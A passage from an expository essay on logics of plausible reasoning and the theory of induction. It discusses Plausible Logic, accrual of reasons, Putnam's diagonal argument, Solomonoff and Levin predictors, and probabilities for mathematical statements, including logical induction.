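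Some of the necessary principles are unsurprising, such as that the logic must distinguish facts from merely plausible claims and that new evidence must be able to remove a conclusion. Others depart sharply from classical logic. Suppose a fair lottery draws 1, 2 or 3. "It isn't 1" is likely, and so is "it isn't 2", but "it is neither 1 nor 2" means that it is 3, which is unlikely. A logic of plausible reasoning must therefore sometimes forbid joining two plausible conclusions with "and". The claims "it isn't 1", "it isn't 2" and "it is 1 or 2" are also each likely, but they cannot all be true. Billington therefore requires any two plausible conclusions to be compatible, but does not require this of three.

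Pollock treats lotteries differently. In a lottery with a million tickets, you have an equally good argument that each ticket will lose, but you know that one will win. He holds that these arguments defeat one another collectively, so you should not conclude that any particular ticket will lose, only that it very likely will. His approach lets a reasoner join conclusions freely with "and". He thought this was essential, and gave the example of a pollster who records 100 answers and is 99 per cent sure of each. The probability that all 100 are right is only about 0.37 if errors are independent, but Pollock thought it absurd to deny that she could justifiably report the exact total. Billington's treatment of "and" seems better here, because the pollster has probably made a mistake somewhere and would do well to say that her total is approximate.

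The three desirable principles are that the logic's algorithms should always settle in finitely many steps whether a claim is provable, that they should never loop, and that the logic should give the correct answer wherever there is an agreed one. Plausible Logic meets the second by keeping a record of the rules already used, so the two it misses must be the first and third. Its algorithms are certain to reach an answer if the rules have only finitely many instances, but not in general. Billington thinks nobody could show that any logic meets the third principle. His system gives the right answers in all his examples, but it might get the next one wrong.

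Plausible Logic has eight algorithms because Billington thinks the same evidence can support different sensible conclusions. To prove a claim that isn't a known fact, an algorithm must find a rule that supports it and prove the rule's conditions. For every opposing rule, it must then either show that the rule's conditions cannot be proved or find a supporting rule that applies and outranks it. The algorithms differ mainly in how easily they dismiss opposing rules.

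Suppose the policeman has two rules, that the man at the window is probably a thief and that someone who owns the shop probably isn't. One neighbour says that the man owns the shop, and an equally reliable neighbour says that he doesn't. Billington's algorithm β cannot prove that the man owns the shop, so it disregards the second rule and concludes that he is a thief. His algorithm π is more cautious. It checks whether there would be a case for ownership if all the evidence against it were ignored. The first neighbour's word provides one, so π does not conclude that the man is a thief.

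Billington compares these two approaches to the standards of proof in civil and criminal trials, "balance of probabilities" and "beyond reasonable doubt". The right choice depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Of the eight algorithms, one proves only facts, four draw plausible conclusions with different degrees of caution, and three help the others to assess opposing evidence. If one of the four proves a conclusion, the less cautious ones prove it too. A user can therefore report the most cautious algorithm that reaches a conclusion, which gives a rough measure of confidence without numbers.

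### Adding up reasons

One principle Billington considers necessary is that a claim is provable exactly when all the evidence for it sufficiently outweighs all the evidence against it. But his algorithms compare rules in pairs, so two weak rules cannot jointly defeat a stronger one unless someone adds a rule that combines them and gives it a high enough priority.

Reasons that are each too weak to justify a conclusion may justify it together. This is called the accrual of reasons, and *Arguments and Defeat* illustrates it with a man called John. He has committed a robbery, which is a reason to punish him, but he is a first offender, and the judge finds this a stronger reason not to. If he had injured someone instead, the judge would also let him off. If he had done both, the two reasons together might be enough to justify punishment.

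Pollock denied that reasons accrue. In *Degrees of justification*, he held that a second argument for a conclusion cannot make it more justified than the stronger of the two does alone, although he allowed a limited accrual of defeat. Verheij disagreed and developed a formal system in which groups of arguments can defeat other groups.

Reasons sometimes accrue, but their strengths cannot simply be added up. In *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, Prakken gives the example of a runner for whom heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home. Together they may be less unpleasant than either alone, or even pleasant enough to be a reason to go running. Similarly, two witnesses who agree can be weaker evidence than one if they come from a group whose members are more likely to back each other up when lying than when telling the truth. Prakken concludes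 that the strength of a combination cannot, in general, be calculated from the strengths of its parts.

Suppose two witnesses each favour guilt by a likelihood ratio of 4, and an alibi favours innocence by a ratio of 10. If the witnesses are independent, their joint ratio is 4 × 4 = 16, and they outweigh the alibi. If the second witness is only repeating what he heard from the first, their joint ratio is 4, and the alibi outweighs them. In both cases the alibi is the strongest single reason and the witnesses are equally strong, so a logic that uses only the ranking of individual reasons must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one of them.

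Prakken adds that when a combination of reasons applies, its parts should no longer count separately. Otherwise rain alone could still keep the runner at home on a day when rain and heat together could not. The combination must also exclude flawed reasons. He therefore proposes testing each reason first, combining those that survive, and then weighing the combination against the combined reasons on the other side. In *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (2019), he later developed a new model of accrual for a widely used argumentation framework, to overcome weaknesses in earlier proposals.

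On Prakken's original approach, someone still has to judge the strength of each combination of reasons separately, and ten reasons can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. Pollock had objected to Bayesianism on similar grounds, arguing that a reasoner with 300 beliefs would need about 10⁹⁰ conditional probabilities for each belief, more than the number of particles in the universe. Bayesian networks largely answer that objection. A logic of reasons also has to represent which facts influence which others, or it can't be used to determine when two witnesses are independent.

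### Where priorities come from

Most of these logics take a ranking of rules as given. The most widely accepted way to produce one is to prefer the more specific rule. For example, birds normally fly and penguins normally don't. Penguins are a kind of bird, so the rule about penguins is more specific, and a penguin probably doesn't fly. This preference makes sense because the rule about penguins already takes into account that they are birds. Lawyers also prefer higher laws to lower ones and later laws to earlier ones, and other reasoners prefer the more reliable source.

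These preferences can conflict, for example when a recent general law contradicts an older specific one. Brewka and colleagues describe a version of default logic in which a reasoner can derive and dispute the priorities. This is a natural way to represent legal argument, but the rules for deriving priorities must then also be justified.

Sometimes no such preference can settle which argument should win. Walton and colleagues recount an ancient Greek example in which two men have fought and each accuses the other of starting it. The smaller man argues that he would hardly have attacked someone so much stronger. The bigger man replies that he would hardly have attacked someone so much weaker, because he knew how it would look in court. Neither argument is more specific or more authoritative, so the jurors have to use their own experience of how people behave to decide which is more plausible.

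Logicians can agree on how rules are ranked and still disagree about what follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a puzzle that can be put as a set of military orders. A captain orders the soldiers to light the stove when it is cold. A major, who outranks him, orders them to keep the window shut when it is cold. A colonel, who outranks both, orders them to open the window whenever the stove is lit. One method is to always follow the highest-ranking order that currently applies. On a cold day, soldiers using it shut the window, then light the stove, and end up disobeying the colonel. Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter reject this method and would have the stove lit and the window open. James Delgrande and Torsten Schaub think the orders are incoherent.

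Another approach is to study how people weigh reasons. *Toward a Formal Theory of Human Plausible Reasoning* (Collins and Michalski, 1981) outlines a theory based on people's answers to a large number of everyday questions. The theory uses four operations, which move from one case to a more general, more specific, similar or dissimilar one. Someone who knows that a crop grows in one region might infer, for example, that it also grows in a region with a similar climate. These operations generate 64 kinds of one-step inference, and many common inferences take two steps.

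The theory also includes degrees of certainty. People know that mumps and fever go together, but they may be more confident in inferring fever from mumps than mumps from fever, so the theory gives the connection a separate certainty in each direction. It takes these certainties from the person being modelled. The 1981 version did not yet include rules for learning such connections from experience.

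### The cost of looking for defeaters

Reasoning without numbers can still be computationally hard. Classical first-order logic is semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can eventually find a proof of every provable formula, though it may run forever on the others. First-order default logic is not even semi-decidable. A reasoner may apply a default only if its condition is consistent with what he accepts, so he must know that no contradiction can be proved. Church's theorem implies that no algorithm can confirm this in every case where it is true. Any correct algorithm will therefore fail to establish some conclusions that follow from the facts and defaults.

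Propositional default logic is decidable, but it is harder than ordinary propositional logic. Even if a computer could answer any question of ordinary propositional logic in one step, it would still have to find a suitable set of defaults to apply, and nobody knows a fast method for that. According to Brewka and colleagues, deciding whether a claim belongs to some extension is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class of problems that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is larger. However, defaults can express some bodies of knowledge exponentially more briefly than classical logic can.

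Pollock responded by changing what we ask of the reasoner. He called a conclusion justified if it is undefeated by the arguments the reasoner has constructed so far, and warranted if it would remain undefeated after all possible reasoning from the same information. Most designers of automated reasoners wanted programs that produced all the warranted conclusions and no others, so they had to use very simple languages. Pollock pointed out that people have to act before their reasoning is finished, since it may never finish. OSCAR likewise acts on its current conclusions and withdraws them if it later finds a defeater, which it can do by further reasoning without new evidence.

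This is a good answer to the objection that uncomputability makes defeasible reasoning impossible. A program can follow fixed rules, reach useful conclusions and correct many of its mistakes, even though no algorithm can list exactly the warranted conclusions. However, the program cannot always determine whether a conclusion is final. Someone checking its work could verify that a conclusion survives every argument constructed so far, but not, in general, that it would survive later ones. Pollock also did not settle how to weigh reasons. He extended his theory in 1995 to cover reasons of different strengths, later decided that the extension was wrong, and published a replacement in 2002 that he thought might be correct.

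## Putnam's proof against a universal learning machine, and Solomonoff's way round it

Carnap hoped that logic could supply the probabilities that Bayesian methods otherwise leave to the person using them. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1963), Putnam set out to prove that no definition of degree of confirmation could match a reasonably good human judge of evidence. In 1964 the researcher Ray Solomonoff, working independently, described a predictor that seems to do what Putnam had ruled out, but no algorithm can compute it.

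### Two conditions that conflict

Putnam considered an endless row of objects, each either red or not. The row can be written as a sequence of symbols, with 1 for a red object and 0 for any other. A prediction method takes the symbols so far and gives a probability that the next one is 1. A pattern is computable if some algorithm gives the correct symbol for any position. An example is the pattern with 1 at every prime-numbered position and 0 elsewhere.

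The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), sets out the two conditions that Putnam imposed on a method. In a slightly simplified form they are:

1. If the sequence follows a computable pattern, the method must eventually give the correct next symbol a probability above 0.5, and must keep doing so from then on.
2. The method must be computable.

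Putnam imposed the first condition because Carnap wanted to reconstruct how good scientists reason, and Putnam thought that scientists would sooner or later notice any computable pattern. He imposed the second because a rule nobody could follow, even with unlimited time and paper, is not an explicit method.

No method meets both conditions. Given any computable method, we can build a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, we compute the probability that the method gives to 1. If it is above 0.5, the next symbol is 0, and otherwise it is 1. This procedure is an algorithm, so the sequence is a computable pattern. But the method never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 0.5, so it fails the first condition.

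Laplace's rule, which gives 1 a probability of (ones + 1)/(n + 2) after n symbols, shows how this works.

| Sequence so far | Probability of 1 | Symbol added | Probability the rule gave that symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence 101010... has an obvious pattern, but even after a million symbols, Laplace's rule assigns the correct next symbol a probability of at most 1/2.

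Laplace's rule misses this pattern because it only counts symbols and ignores their order. A better rule would keep two counts, one of the symbols that have followed a 1 and one of those that have followed a 0, and apply Laplace's formula to each. This rule soon learns to predict 101010.... But applying the same construction to it produces 110 followed by 1100 repeated forever, which is also a simple pattern. A rule that used the previous two symbols would learn to predict that sequence but would still miss another. Putnam's proof shows that every computable improvement will miss some computable sequence.

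### Carnap's replies

Carnap had a good excuse for ignoring order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that he required probabilities to stay the same when two individuals swap places, so 101010 and 111000 must be equally probable. He meant this requirement for collections with no natural order, and told Putnam that the difficulty did not affect the methods he had published. But he planned to extend his logic to ordered sequences, where the difficulty would have applied.

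For ordered sequences, Carnap proposed considering only laws of finite span, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on a fixed number of symbols immediately before it. The pattern 101010... has a span of one, and 1100 repeated has a span of two. The prime-number pattern has no finite span, because predicting it requires knowing the position in the sequence. Putnam had argued that existing scientific methods could establish a law like the prime-number pattern, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods must be able to do so too. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law.

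Carnap's restriction removes the conflict. Without randomness, a law of finite span produces a sequence that eventually repeats, and an algorithm can list all such sequences. A method that gives each of them some prior probability is computable and learns them all. Putnam's construction still produces a computable pattern that this method fails to learn, but that pattern never starts repeating, so Carnap could disregard it.

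The restriction is sensible for physics, whose basic laws do not refer to particular places or dates, but it is too narrow for plausible inference in general. An astronomer who received radio pulses at every prime-numbered second, and at no others, would notice the pattern and suspect that someone was sending the pulses.

Carnap was also less ambitious than Putnam's argument suggests. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg 2018) quotes him as agreeing that no machine could invent scientific theories. He believed only that a machine could in many cases work out how strongly given observations support a given hypothesis. He also said that degree of confirmation is not computable in general, because inductive logic contains deductive logic, which is undecidable for rich enough languages.

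### Does testing hypotheses escape the proof?

Putnam's deeper complaint was that Carnap's approach goes from observations to predictions without using theories. He wrote that if a correct degree of confirmation existed and a computer could calculate it, "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)", a conclusion he took to be absurd.

Putnam offered the hypothetico-deductive method as an alternative that meets both conditions. Scientists keep a list of hypotheses in the order in which people propose them, and predict with the first one that fits all the data so far. Suppose the list is "always 1", "1010 repeated" and "1100 repeated", and the data begin 110. The second symbol refutes "1010 repeated" and the third refutes "always 1", so the scientists use "1100 repeated". If someone proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually make only correct predictions,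 because only finitely many hypotheses come before it and the data will refute each one that makes a false prediction.

The weak point is the condition that someone proposes the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg distinguishes the general recipe from the particular methods that result when someone supplies a list of hypotheses. If an algorithm generates the list, the method is computable, and Putnam's construction produces a pattern that the method misses. A list containing every computable hypothesis would avoid this, but no algorithm can generate one. Putnam knew this, so he treated the source of hypotheses as outside the method.

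Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour asked in 1994 why Carnap's methods should not have the same outside help. A Bayesian can also give each hypothesis on a list a positive prior probability, and will learn the true hypothesis if it is on the list. Sterkenburg concludes that the two approaches are in exactly the same position, since each can accommodate any given computable hypothesis but no computable version of either can accommodate all of them.

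Belot's results are even worse for the hypothetico-deductive method. A sequence is self-describing if it begins with some number k of 0s followed by a 1, and program number k generates the whole sequence. An algorithm can learn every self-describing sequence by counting the initial 0s and then running the program with that number. It makes only one mistake on each sequence, when the first 1 appears. But no hypothetico-deductive method with a computable list of hypotheses can learn them all. A computable Bayesian method can, although the probabilities it gives to correct symbols sometimes barely exceed 0.5. So among computable methods, Bayesian ones are more powerful than hypothetico-deductive ones, which is the opposite of what Putnam claimed.

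### Solomonoff's mixture

Solomonoff wanted a method of prediction at least as good as any other anyone might propose. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) starts with Solomonoff's simplest proposal, which combines the predictions of all computable methods.

A hypothesis here is a probability measure μ. It gives a probability μ(x) to every finite sequence x, so that the empty sequence has probability 1 and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). For a fair coin, every sequence of n symbols has probability 1/2ⁿ. For the hypothesis "1010 repeated", a sequence has probability 1 if it fits the pattern and 0 otherwise.

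A mixture gives each hypothesis μᵢ a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and defines

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + ...

After the sequence x, the mixture's probability that the next symbol is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). This is Bayesian updating with the weights as the prior. Here is a mixture of three hypotheses, with weights of 1/2 for a fair coin and 1/4 for each of the other two.

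| Sequence so far | Fair coin's term | "Always 1" term | "1010 repeated" term | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 5/6 |
| 101 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| 1010 | 1/32 | 0 | 1/4 | 17/18 |

After four symbols the mixture gives the correct next symbol a probability of about 0.94, whereas Laplace's rule gives it 0.5.

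We can compare predictors over a long sequence by adding up their losses. A predictor that gives probability p to the symbol that comes next has a loss of −log₂ p bits for that symbol, so the loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2, 2 bits when p is 1/4, and zero when p is 1. The regret of one predictor relative to another is its total loss minus the other's.

The mixture's regret relative to the predictor based on μᵢ is at most −log₂ w(i). A predictor's total log loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the whole of x, because the probabilities of the successive symbols multiply. The sum ξ(x) includes the term w(i)μᵢ(x) and has no negative terms, so ξ(x) is at least w(i)μᵢ(x). Taking −log₂ of both sides gives the bound.

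The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight 1/1024 by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence continues. A predictor would incur the same extra loss by giving probability 1/2 to each of ten symbols that another predictor foresaw with certainty. On the sequence 101010..., Laplace's rule has a loss of about 11.4 bits over the first ten symbols and roughly one more bit for every further symbol, while the three-part mixture has a total loss of only 2 bits over the endless sequence.

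The mixture can include every computable measure with a positive weight, because there are only countably many programs. The bound then covers every computable predictor at once. It also implies that the mixture meets Putnam's first condition. A predictor that assigns probability 1 to the true pattern has zero loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most −log₂ w(i) bits. Each time the mixture gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.5 or less, its loss grows by at least one bit, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

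The regret bound holds on every sequence, however it is produced. Sterkenburg contrasts it with a second guarantee, that the mixture's predictions almost certainly converge to the true probabilities if nature generates the data by a computable process. Nobody knows whether nature does. The regret bound doesn't need this assumption because it only compares the mixture with other methods. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to justify induction in a similar way, by arguing that it works if any method does.

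However, nobody can use the mixture as a method, because it is not computable, even though it does about as well as every algorithm or better. Listing all the computable measures would require picking out the programs that always finish, which no algorithm can do. No other way of computing the mixture would work either, because it meets Putnam's first condition and so cannot meet the second.

### Levin's larger class

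Around 1970, Leonid Levin, a student of the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made another of Solomonoff's ideas rigorous. He enlarged the class of hypotheses to include programs that may never finish. As with ordinary functions, an algorithm can list all the programs if it doesn't have to exclude those that never finish.

A universal machine can run any program. Suppose its program is an endless series of coin tosses, and let Q(x) be the probability that its output begins with the sequence x. A 10-bit program that prints x adds 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024, to this probability, and a 20-bit program adds about a millionth. Sequences with short programs are therefore more probable.

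Q is a semi-measure rather than an ordinary probability measure, because Q(x0) + Q(x1) can be less than Q(x). This happens when some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else. Q is also only semi-computable, meaning that an algorithm can approximate it from below. The algorithm runs all programs in parallel and adds each program's contribution once that program prints x. The estimate rises towards Q(x), but in general nobody can tell how far below Q(x) it still is.

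Q is a weighted mixture of all the semi-computable semi-measures, and it belongs to that class itself. It has a regret bound against every member of the class, which includes all the computable measures. Levin seems to have escaped Putnam's argument by slightly relaxing the second condition.

The difficulty is that a prediction is a ratio of two values of Q, Q(x1)/Q(x). The estimates of both values can only rise as the computation continues, but their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose that after an hour the estimates are 0.02 for Q(x1) and 0.03 for Q(x), so the estimated probability of a 1 is about 0.67. If an hour later the first estimate is still 0.02 but the second has risen to 0.05, the estimated probability has fallen to 0.4.

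Perhaps some other algorithm could approximate the predictions from below. Sterkenburg rules this out with an argument close to Putnam's original one. Suppose that there were such an algorithm, and use it to build a sequence:

1. The sequence 111... is computable, so after enough 1s the predictor must give another 1 a probability above 0.5. Run the algorithm on 1, 11, 111 and so on in parallel until one of its estimates exceeds 0.5. Write down that many 1s, and then a 0.
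2. Continuing from there with 1s forever would also give a computable sequence. The same search therefore finds a number of further 1s after which the predictor again gives 1 a probability above 0.5. Write down that many 1s, and then another 0.
3. Repeat the second step forever.

Every search ends, so the sequence is computable. Estimates from below are enough for the searches, because once an estimate exceeds 0.5, the true probability must too. But the sequence contains infinitely many 0s, and before each of them the predictor gave 1 a probability above 0.5. The predictor therefore never learns the sequence. This contradicts its regret bound, so the algorithm cannot exist.

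The predictions are still limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm produces estimates that eventually settle on the right value but may move away from it before then. Counting every limit-computable predictor as a method would not save the approach, because for any such predictor, Putnam's construction gives a limit-computable sequence that the predictor never learns. Sterkenburg points out that the same thing happens at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable functions.

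Anyone using Solomonoff's predictor would also have to stop calculating at some point and make a prediction. If they use a computable rule to decide when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable method, which misses some computable pattern. Without such a rule, no one could carry out the procedure.

Computable methods can do better if they are allowed to give no answer at times and to make occasional mistakes. Belot describes an algorithm that, after n symbols, runs roughly the first log₂ n programs in parallel. It predicts with the first one it finds that reproduces all the data and supplies a next symbol. A program that leads to a false prediction no longer fits the data, so the algorithm never uses it again and makes only about 20 false predictions in the first million symbols. If program number N generates the sequence, the algorithm answers every time after the first 2ᴺ symbols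 and its error rate falls to zero, though on some computable patterns it never stops making mistakes. During those first 2ᴺ symbols, it may search forever for a program that fits, and its user has no general way to know whether to keep waiting.

### Which universal machine?

Solomonoff's predictor also depends on the choice of universal machine, which is like the choice of a programming language. Programs that are short in one language may be long in another. After a thousand 1s, a predictor based on an ordinary language would probably favour another 1. But someone could design a language with a very short command for "a thousand 1s, then 0s forever", and a predictor based on that language could favour a 0.

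Supporters point out that any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program for a sequence by at most a constant. But the constant can be arbitrarily large. If the translation program is 100 bits long, the probabilities that two machines give to the same sequence could differ by a factor of around 2¹⁰⁰. Sterkenburg notes that for any given sequence, one can choose two machines to produce any ratio between their probabilities.

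The choice of machine also weakens the claim that Solomonoff justified Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. His predictor favours sequences with short programs, but a program's length depends on the machine. The predictor's guarantees come from giving every hypothesis in the class a positive weight, and many ways of assigning the weights would work. Sterkenburg concludes that simplicity does not help explain why the predictor succeeds.

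A better defence is that the choice hardly matters in the long run, because two Solomonoff predictors almost certainly converge to the same predictions if a computable process generates the data. Supporters respond to the problem of uncomputability by treating the predictor as an ideal to approximate, for example by limiting how many steps each program may run or by training a neural network to imitate the predictor.

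In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that supporters cannot use both answers. The guarantee of convergence depends on giving every computable hypothesis a positive weight, which no computable approximation can do. Each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations can exclude different sequences. Two people using different approximations might therefore never agree, even if they see the same data forever. Supporters can keep the guarantee only with a predictor that nobody can use. If they accept an approximation, they have to justify choosing it over others.

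On the sequence 101010..., the three-part mixture becomes almost certain of each symbol, while Laplace's rule stays near 1/2. Sterkenburg points out that any computable method, including Laplace's rule, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor for some choice of universal machine and some limit on computation. Advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor therefore gives no reason to prefer the mixture to Laplace's rule.

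The dilemma seems to me to refute the claim that Solomonoff found an objective starting point for usable methods, but the regret bound still holds for any computable mixture. For example, an equally weighted mixture of a thousand computable predictors will have a total log loss at most 10 bits higher than the best one's. This guarantee is useful, but someone has to choose which predictors to include.

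### No free lunch

In machine learning, the "no free lunch" results show that no learning method succeeds in all circumstances. A simple one concerns the eight possible sequences of three symbols, each 0 or 1. A method that guesses every symbol in every sequence makes 24 guesses. Exactly 12 will be right, whatever the method, because after any given beginning half of the sequences continue with 0 and half with 1. Always guessing that the last symbol will repeat therefore does exactly as well as always guessing that it will change.

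This result averages over all sequences equally, which amounts to assuming that each symbol is a fair coin toss, so past symbols give no information about future ones. Anyone who thinks the world contains patterns can reject that assumption. Putnam's result is harder to dismiss, because each method fails on a sequence that does follow a pattern.

Belot shows that an algorithm that always gives an answer can master only a small class of sequences. Suppose that, in the long run, it guesses right more than half the time on every sequence in some class of computable patterns. Two players take turns adding blocks of symbols to a sequence. The first wants the endless result to belong to the class, and the second wants to keep it out. Belot proves that the second player always has a computable winning strategy, which is to keep adding symbols that the algorithm guesses wrongly until its success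 rate falls below a third. The class is small in the sense that the second player can win whatever the first does.

Sterkenburg advises accepting that every usable method relies on assumptions about the data, and asking when those assumptions are appropriate. Carnap's finite-span laws are one such assumption. The regret bound doesn't make such assumptions unnecessary, because it only guarantees that a mixture does nearly as well as its best component, which may still do badly.

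### Do people escape the proof?

Putnam proved that for every computable method there is a computable pattern that the method never learns. But no single computable pattern defeats every computable method, because for each pattern there is a simple program that predicts it and nothing else. His proof therefore doesn't identify any prediction task that people can do and machines cannot.

A child who continues 101010... does better than Laplace's rule, but so does the three-part mixture. To show that people do better than all algorithms, Putnam would need to show that people meet his first condition, which he more or less took for granted. If people's predictions follow some algorithm, his construction applies to them too, and there is a computable pattern that they would never learn. A program can add new hypotheses to its list, as scientists do, and Putnam's proof gives no reason to believe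 that inventing them is beyond every algorithm.

There is also good evidence that people fail to notice many computable patterns. Modern encryption relies on programs that turn a short secret key into a long, random-looking string of symbols. The string follows a computable pattern, but as far as anyone knows, nobody who sees only the string can predict the next symbol better than chance. Given unlimited time, a person could try every key, but a computer could do the same.

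A computable method can also learn a great many patterns, such as every pattern whose nth symbol some program produces within n³ steps. The method lists all programs, stops each one at the time limit, and treats any missing symbol as 0. The resulting list is computable and contains all of these patterns, so a mixture over it learns them. The limit could also be 2ⁿ steps, though the mixture would take far longer to run. The patterns that such a method misses take longer than the limit to generate, and it is doubtful that people can recognise patterns that are so hard to compute. Putnam's proof therefore does not rule out an algorithm that predicts as well as the best human reasoners.

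## Probabilities for mathematical statements

Solomonoff's predictor and its rivals predict symbols that nobody has seen yet. Mathematicians face a different kind of uncertainty, since the answer they want may already follow from what they know. In 1995 Olivier Ramaré proved that every even number is the sum of at most six primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall being tempted to become more confident in Goldbach's conjecture because of Ramaré's result, and they ask how much more confident it should have made them.

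Mathematicians rely on such judgements to choose which conjectures to try to prove. Banks also rely on them, because their encryption is secure only if certain problems have no fast algorithm, which nobody has proved.

### The trouble with logical certainty

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about mathematical statements that follow from known axioms. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, so someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from them. Suppose the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is 8. This follows from the definition of π, so a reasoner who obeys the rules of probability must give it probability 1 before calculating anything. A person who hasn't done the calculation would more sensibly give it 1/10. Philosophers call this unrealistic requirement logical omniscience.

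The Bayesian explanation of Pólya's patterns works only if the conjecture and its consequence have probabilities other than 0 and 1. But any conjecture that follows from the axioms has probability 1, and any that contradicts them has probability 0. The explanation therefore fails for many of the conjectures that Pólya wanted to understand.

### A language rich enough for science

Putnam's 1963 proof needed only a row of objects, each either red or not red. But he also wanted inductive logic to cover a language in which scientists could state all their hypotheses. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how this demand conflicts with his demand for computable probabilities.

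A language for science must include at least arithmetic. Even the hypothesis that the red objects are exactly those in prime-numbered positions needs multiplication to state it. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir took the language of arithmetic, added words such as "red" for observable properties, and proposed three axioms for a probability P over all its sentences:

- A sentence has probability 1 if it is true whatever the observations turn out to be. This includes every truth of arithmetic.
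- If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities.
- The probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has it.

No computable P satisfies these axioms, and no arithmetically definable P does either. P is arithmetically definable if a formula of arithmetic specifies its values to any desired precision. This definability is a much weaker requirement than computability, and even limit-computable functions meet it.

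The proof uses a theorem by the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Tarski's theorem rests on another diagonal argument. We give every sentence a code number and list all formulas with one blank as F₀(x), F₁(x) and so on. If some formula held of exactly the codes of true sentences, we could write "Fₓ(x) is not true" as a formula of arithmetic. That formula would be on the list, say at number k. But then Fₖ(k) would be true exactly if it was not true, which is impossible.

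Suppose that P satisfies the three axioms and is arithmetically definable. Every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1, and every false one has probability 0 because its negation is true and their probabilities add up to 1. The formula "the sentence with code n has probability 1" would therefore hold for exactly the true sentences, contradicting Tarski's theorem.

Gaifman and Snir knew this and proposed calling P definable if a formula gives its values for simple combinations of observations, such as "object 5 is red and object 6 is not", since these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that such sentences contain no arithmetic apart from names for numbers, so the proposal removes the reason for having a rich language.

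### What weaker axioms gain

A reasoner who obeys the third axiom must be certain from the start, and correct, about whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. A calculation can settle whether any particular even number is the sum of two primes, and any reasonable axioms give the results of such calculations probability 1. So if the conjecture is true, "every even number from 4 to n is the sum of two primes" has probability 1 for every n, and by the third axiom so does the whole conjecture. If the conjecture is false, a calculation refutes it, so its probability is 0.

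Mercier and colleagues prove that if the language describes only the ordinary whole numbers, the first two axioms imply the third, so deleting the third changes nothing. They therefore replace truth with provability. A sentence must now have probability 1 only if it follows from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Probabilities must add up only for sentences whose incompatibility follows from those axioms.

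Some limit-computable probabilities meet these weaker conditions. One construction goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. It gives accepted sentences probability 1 and all others 0. An algorithm can approximate the result by accepting sentences provisionally and reversing a decision whenever it finds a refutation. Evidence never changes a probability of 0 or 1, so Mercier and colleagues mix several of these constructions, which start from different assumptions about the observations, to get probabilities that evidence can change.

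However, no computable probability meets even the weaker conditions. If one did, an algorithm could go through all the sentences again, keeping either each sentence or its negation so that the sentences kept so far always had a positive probability of all being true. At least one choice would always work, and the algorithm could find one by calculating the probabilities precisely enough. The sentences kept would never contradict each other or the axioms, because a contradiction has probability 0. The algorithm would therefore decide every sentence of arithmetic consistently with the Peano axioms, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies is impossible.

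No algorithm can approximate such a probability from below either, although one can approximate Levin's Q that way. A lower bound on the probability of "not A" gives an upper bound on the probability of A, so approximating both probabilities from below would make them computable.

Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable probabilities no more useful in practice than undefinable ones, because the user never knows how far an estimate is from its final value. They suggest a weaker requirement, under which someone who has learned A and that A implies B should be certain of B but need not know every theorem in advance. They also note that physics needs real and complex analysis, which would probably make computable probabilities even harder to find.

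### Prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues allow a reasoner's probabilities to be inconsistent at first but require them to improve. Every day the reasoner sets prices for shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence turns out to be true, and its price is the sentence's probability. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to the known results.

Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This criterion is less strict than the Dutch book argument, which forbids any set of prices that guarantees a loss, however hard the loss is to find.

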